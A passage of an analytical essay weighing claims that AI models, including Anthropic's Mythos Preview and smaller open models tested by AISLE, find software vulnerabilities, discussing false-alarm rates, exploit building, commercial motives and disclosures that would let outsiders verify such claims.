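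All eight models detected the first flaw, a buffer overflow in FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The second was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a comparison that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are very far apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

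After a reader objected that the models might report a flaw in any code, Fort also gave six of them the patched FreeBSD function. With three runs per model on each version, they found the flaw in the original in all 18 runs, but also reported a flaw in the patched version in 12 of 18. Three models did so in every run. They had described the original overflow correctly, so they were not just guessing, but they could not tell that the patch had removed it.

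False alarms matter much more in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model recognises all ten but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about 2% of its reports would be real. At the 67% error rate in AISLE's test, it would raise about 6,700. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, because the test used freshly patched functions, which look very much like flawed ones. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* made a similar objection, comparing Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw.

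Fort accepts that the test shows the most these models could achieve in a fully autonomous search, since AISLE gave them the right code and often a hint about the flaw. But he argues that a well-designed scanning system would also narrow the search before a model judges the code. Anthropic's system ranks files by how exposed they are and runs many copies of the model on them. This is a good reply, but AISLE selected the code after Anthropic had revealed where the flaws were, whereas a real system has to select it without that information and then discard the false alarms.

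The smaller models also fell short on the FreeBSD exploit. The attack was too large for the available space, so Mythos Preview had split it across 15 network requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though several suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not run. This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview had a clearer lead at building exploits than at finding flaws.

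AISLE's record on real software is better evidence that others can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. According to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the company found 20 of the 23 zero-days disclosed in three consecutive releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In the April 2026 release, the maintainers credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. The credits are public, so readers can check them.

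AISLE's record does not support Fort's conclusion that AISLE "undoubtedly" matches Mythos Preview at discovery. It is not known how long Anthropic spent on OpenSSL, and Anthropic may have had other findings that were still secret. The record also does not show what small models can do alone, because AISLE's system combines several models, at times including Anthropic's, with its own software and expertise. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort separated this record from what he called "toy experiments" with tiny models.

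AISLE's results still spread widely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted them. The Decoder covered them and a second study under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which goes well beyond AISLE's evidence. So a competitor's claims can gain support as easily as a developer's.

If AISLE is largely right about discovery, defenders can do much of this work with open models, without waiting for admission to a restricted programme. But attackers can use the same models, so the head start Anthropic gave its partners would help them less than the company suggests.

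### What a commercial motive does and does not show

A company can profit from a true claim. The wolfSSL flaw was critical whether or not finding it helped Anthropic sell subscriptions. Commercial pressure can also improve accuracy, because a security team that wastes a week on false alarms may cancel its contract. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although the restriction also brought the model much publicity.

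Paying customers can provide better evidence than testimonials. People can praise a free tool without spending anything on it, whereas a company that keeps paying for scans from its own budget presumably finds them useful. OpenAI may soon have such evidence, because existing Codex Security customers must opt in before it charges them. The share who opt in and are still scanning six months later would be stronger evidence than more testimonials.

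However, sales are weak evidence of a net benefit. A customer pays for its own protection and has no reason to consider how much the same model helps attackers elsewhere. A company that suffers no break-in also cannot easily tell whether the product prevented one. Some companies will buy out of fear, or to show an insurer that they did something.

### Disclosures that would let outsiders check

A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the seller's word. Developers could provide much of it without revealing unpatched flaws:

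- **Findings:** OpenAI and Google could publish hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does, together with the maintainers' verdicts and severity ratings as they arrive. Fort argues that acceptance by maintainers is the measure that matters, and it is one that no vendor can award itself.
- **A random sample:** an outside body bound to secrecy, such as ENISA, could examine 300 of Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates. If it chose them at random, it could estimate the share of real flaws to within about six percentage points.
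- **Money:** each announcement could separate cash from credit, value the credit at a published price and later report how much recipients had used. Each testimonial could state whether the speaker's employer received free access or sells a product built on the model.
- **Partners' results:** a developer could agree on the questions before a trial starts, then publish the response rate and the answers from everyone who took part, including those who found little.
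- **Comparisons between models:** an independent tester could run a restricted model and several open ones on the same whole codebases, with equal budgets and no hints. The test should include repaired code, count false alarms and score exploits separately. The tester could publish the transcripts once maintainers had fixed the flaws.
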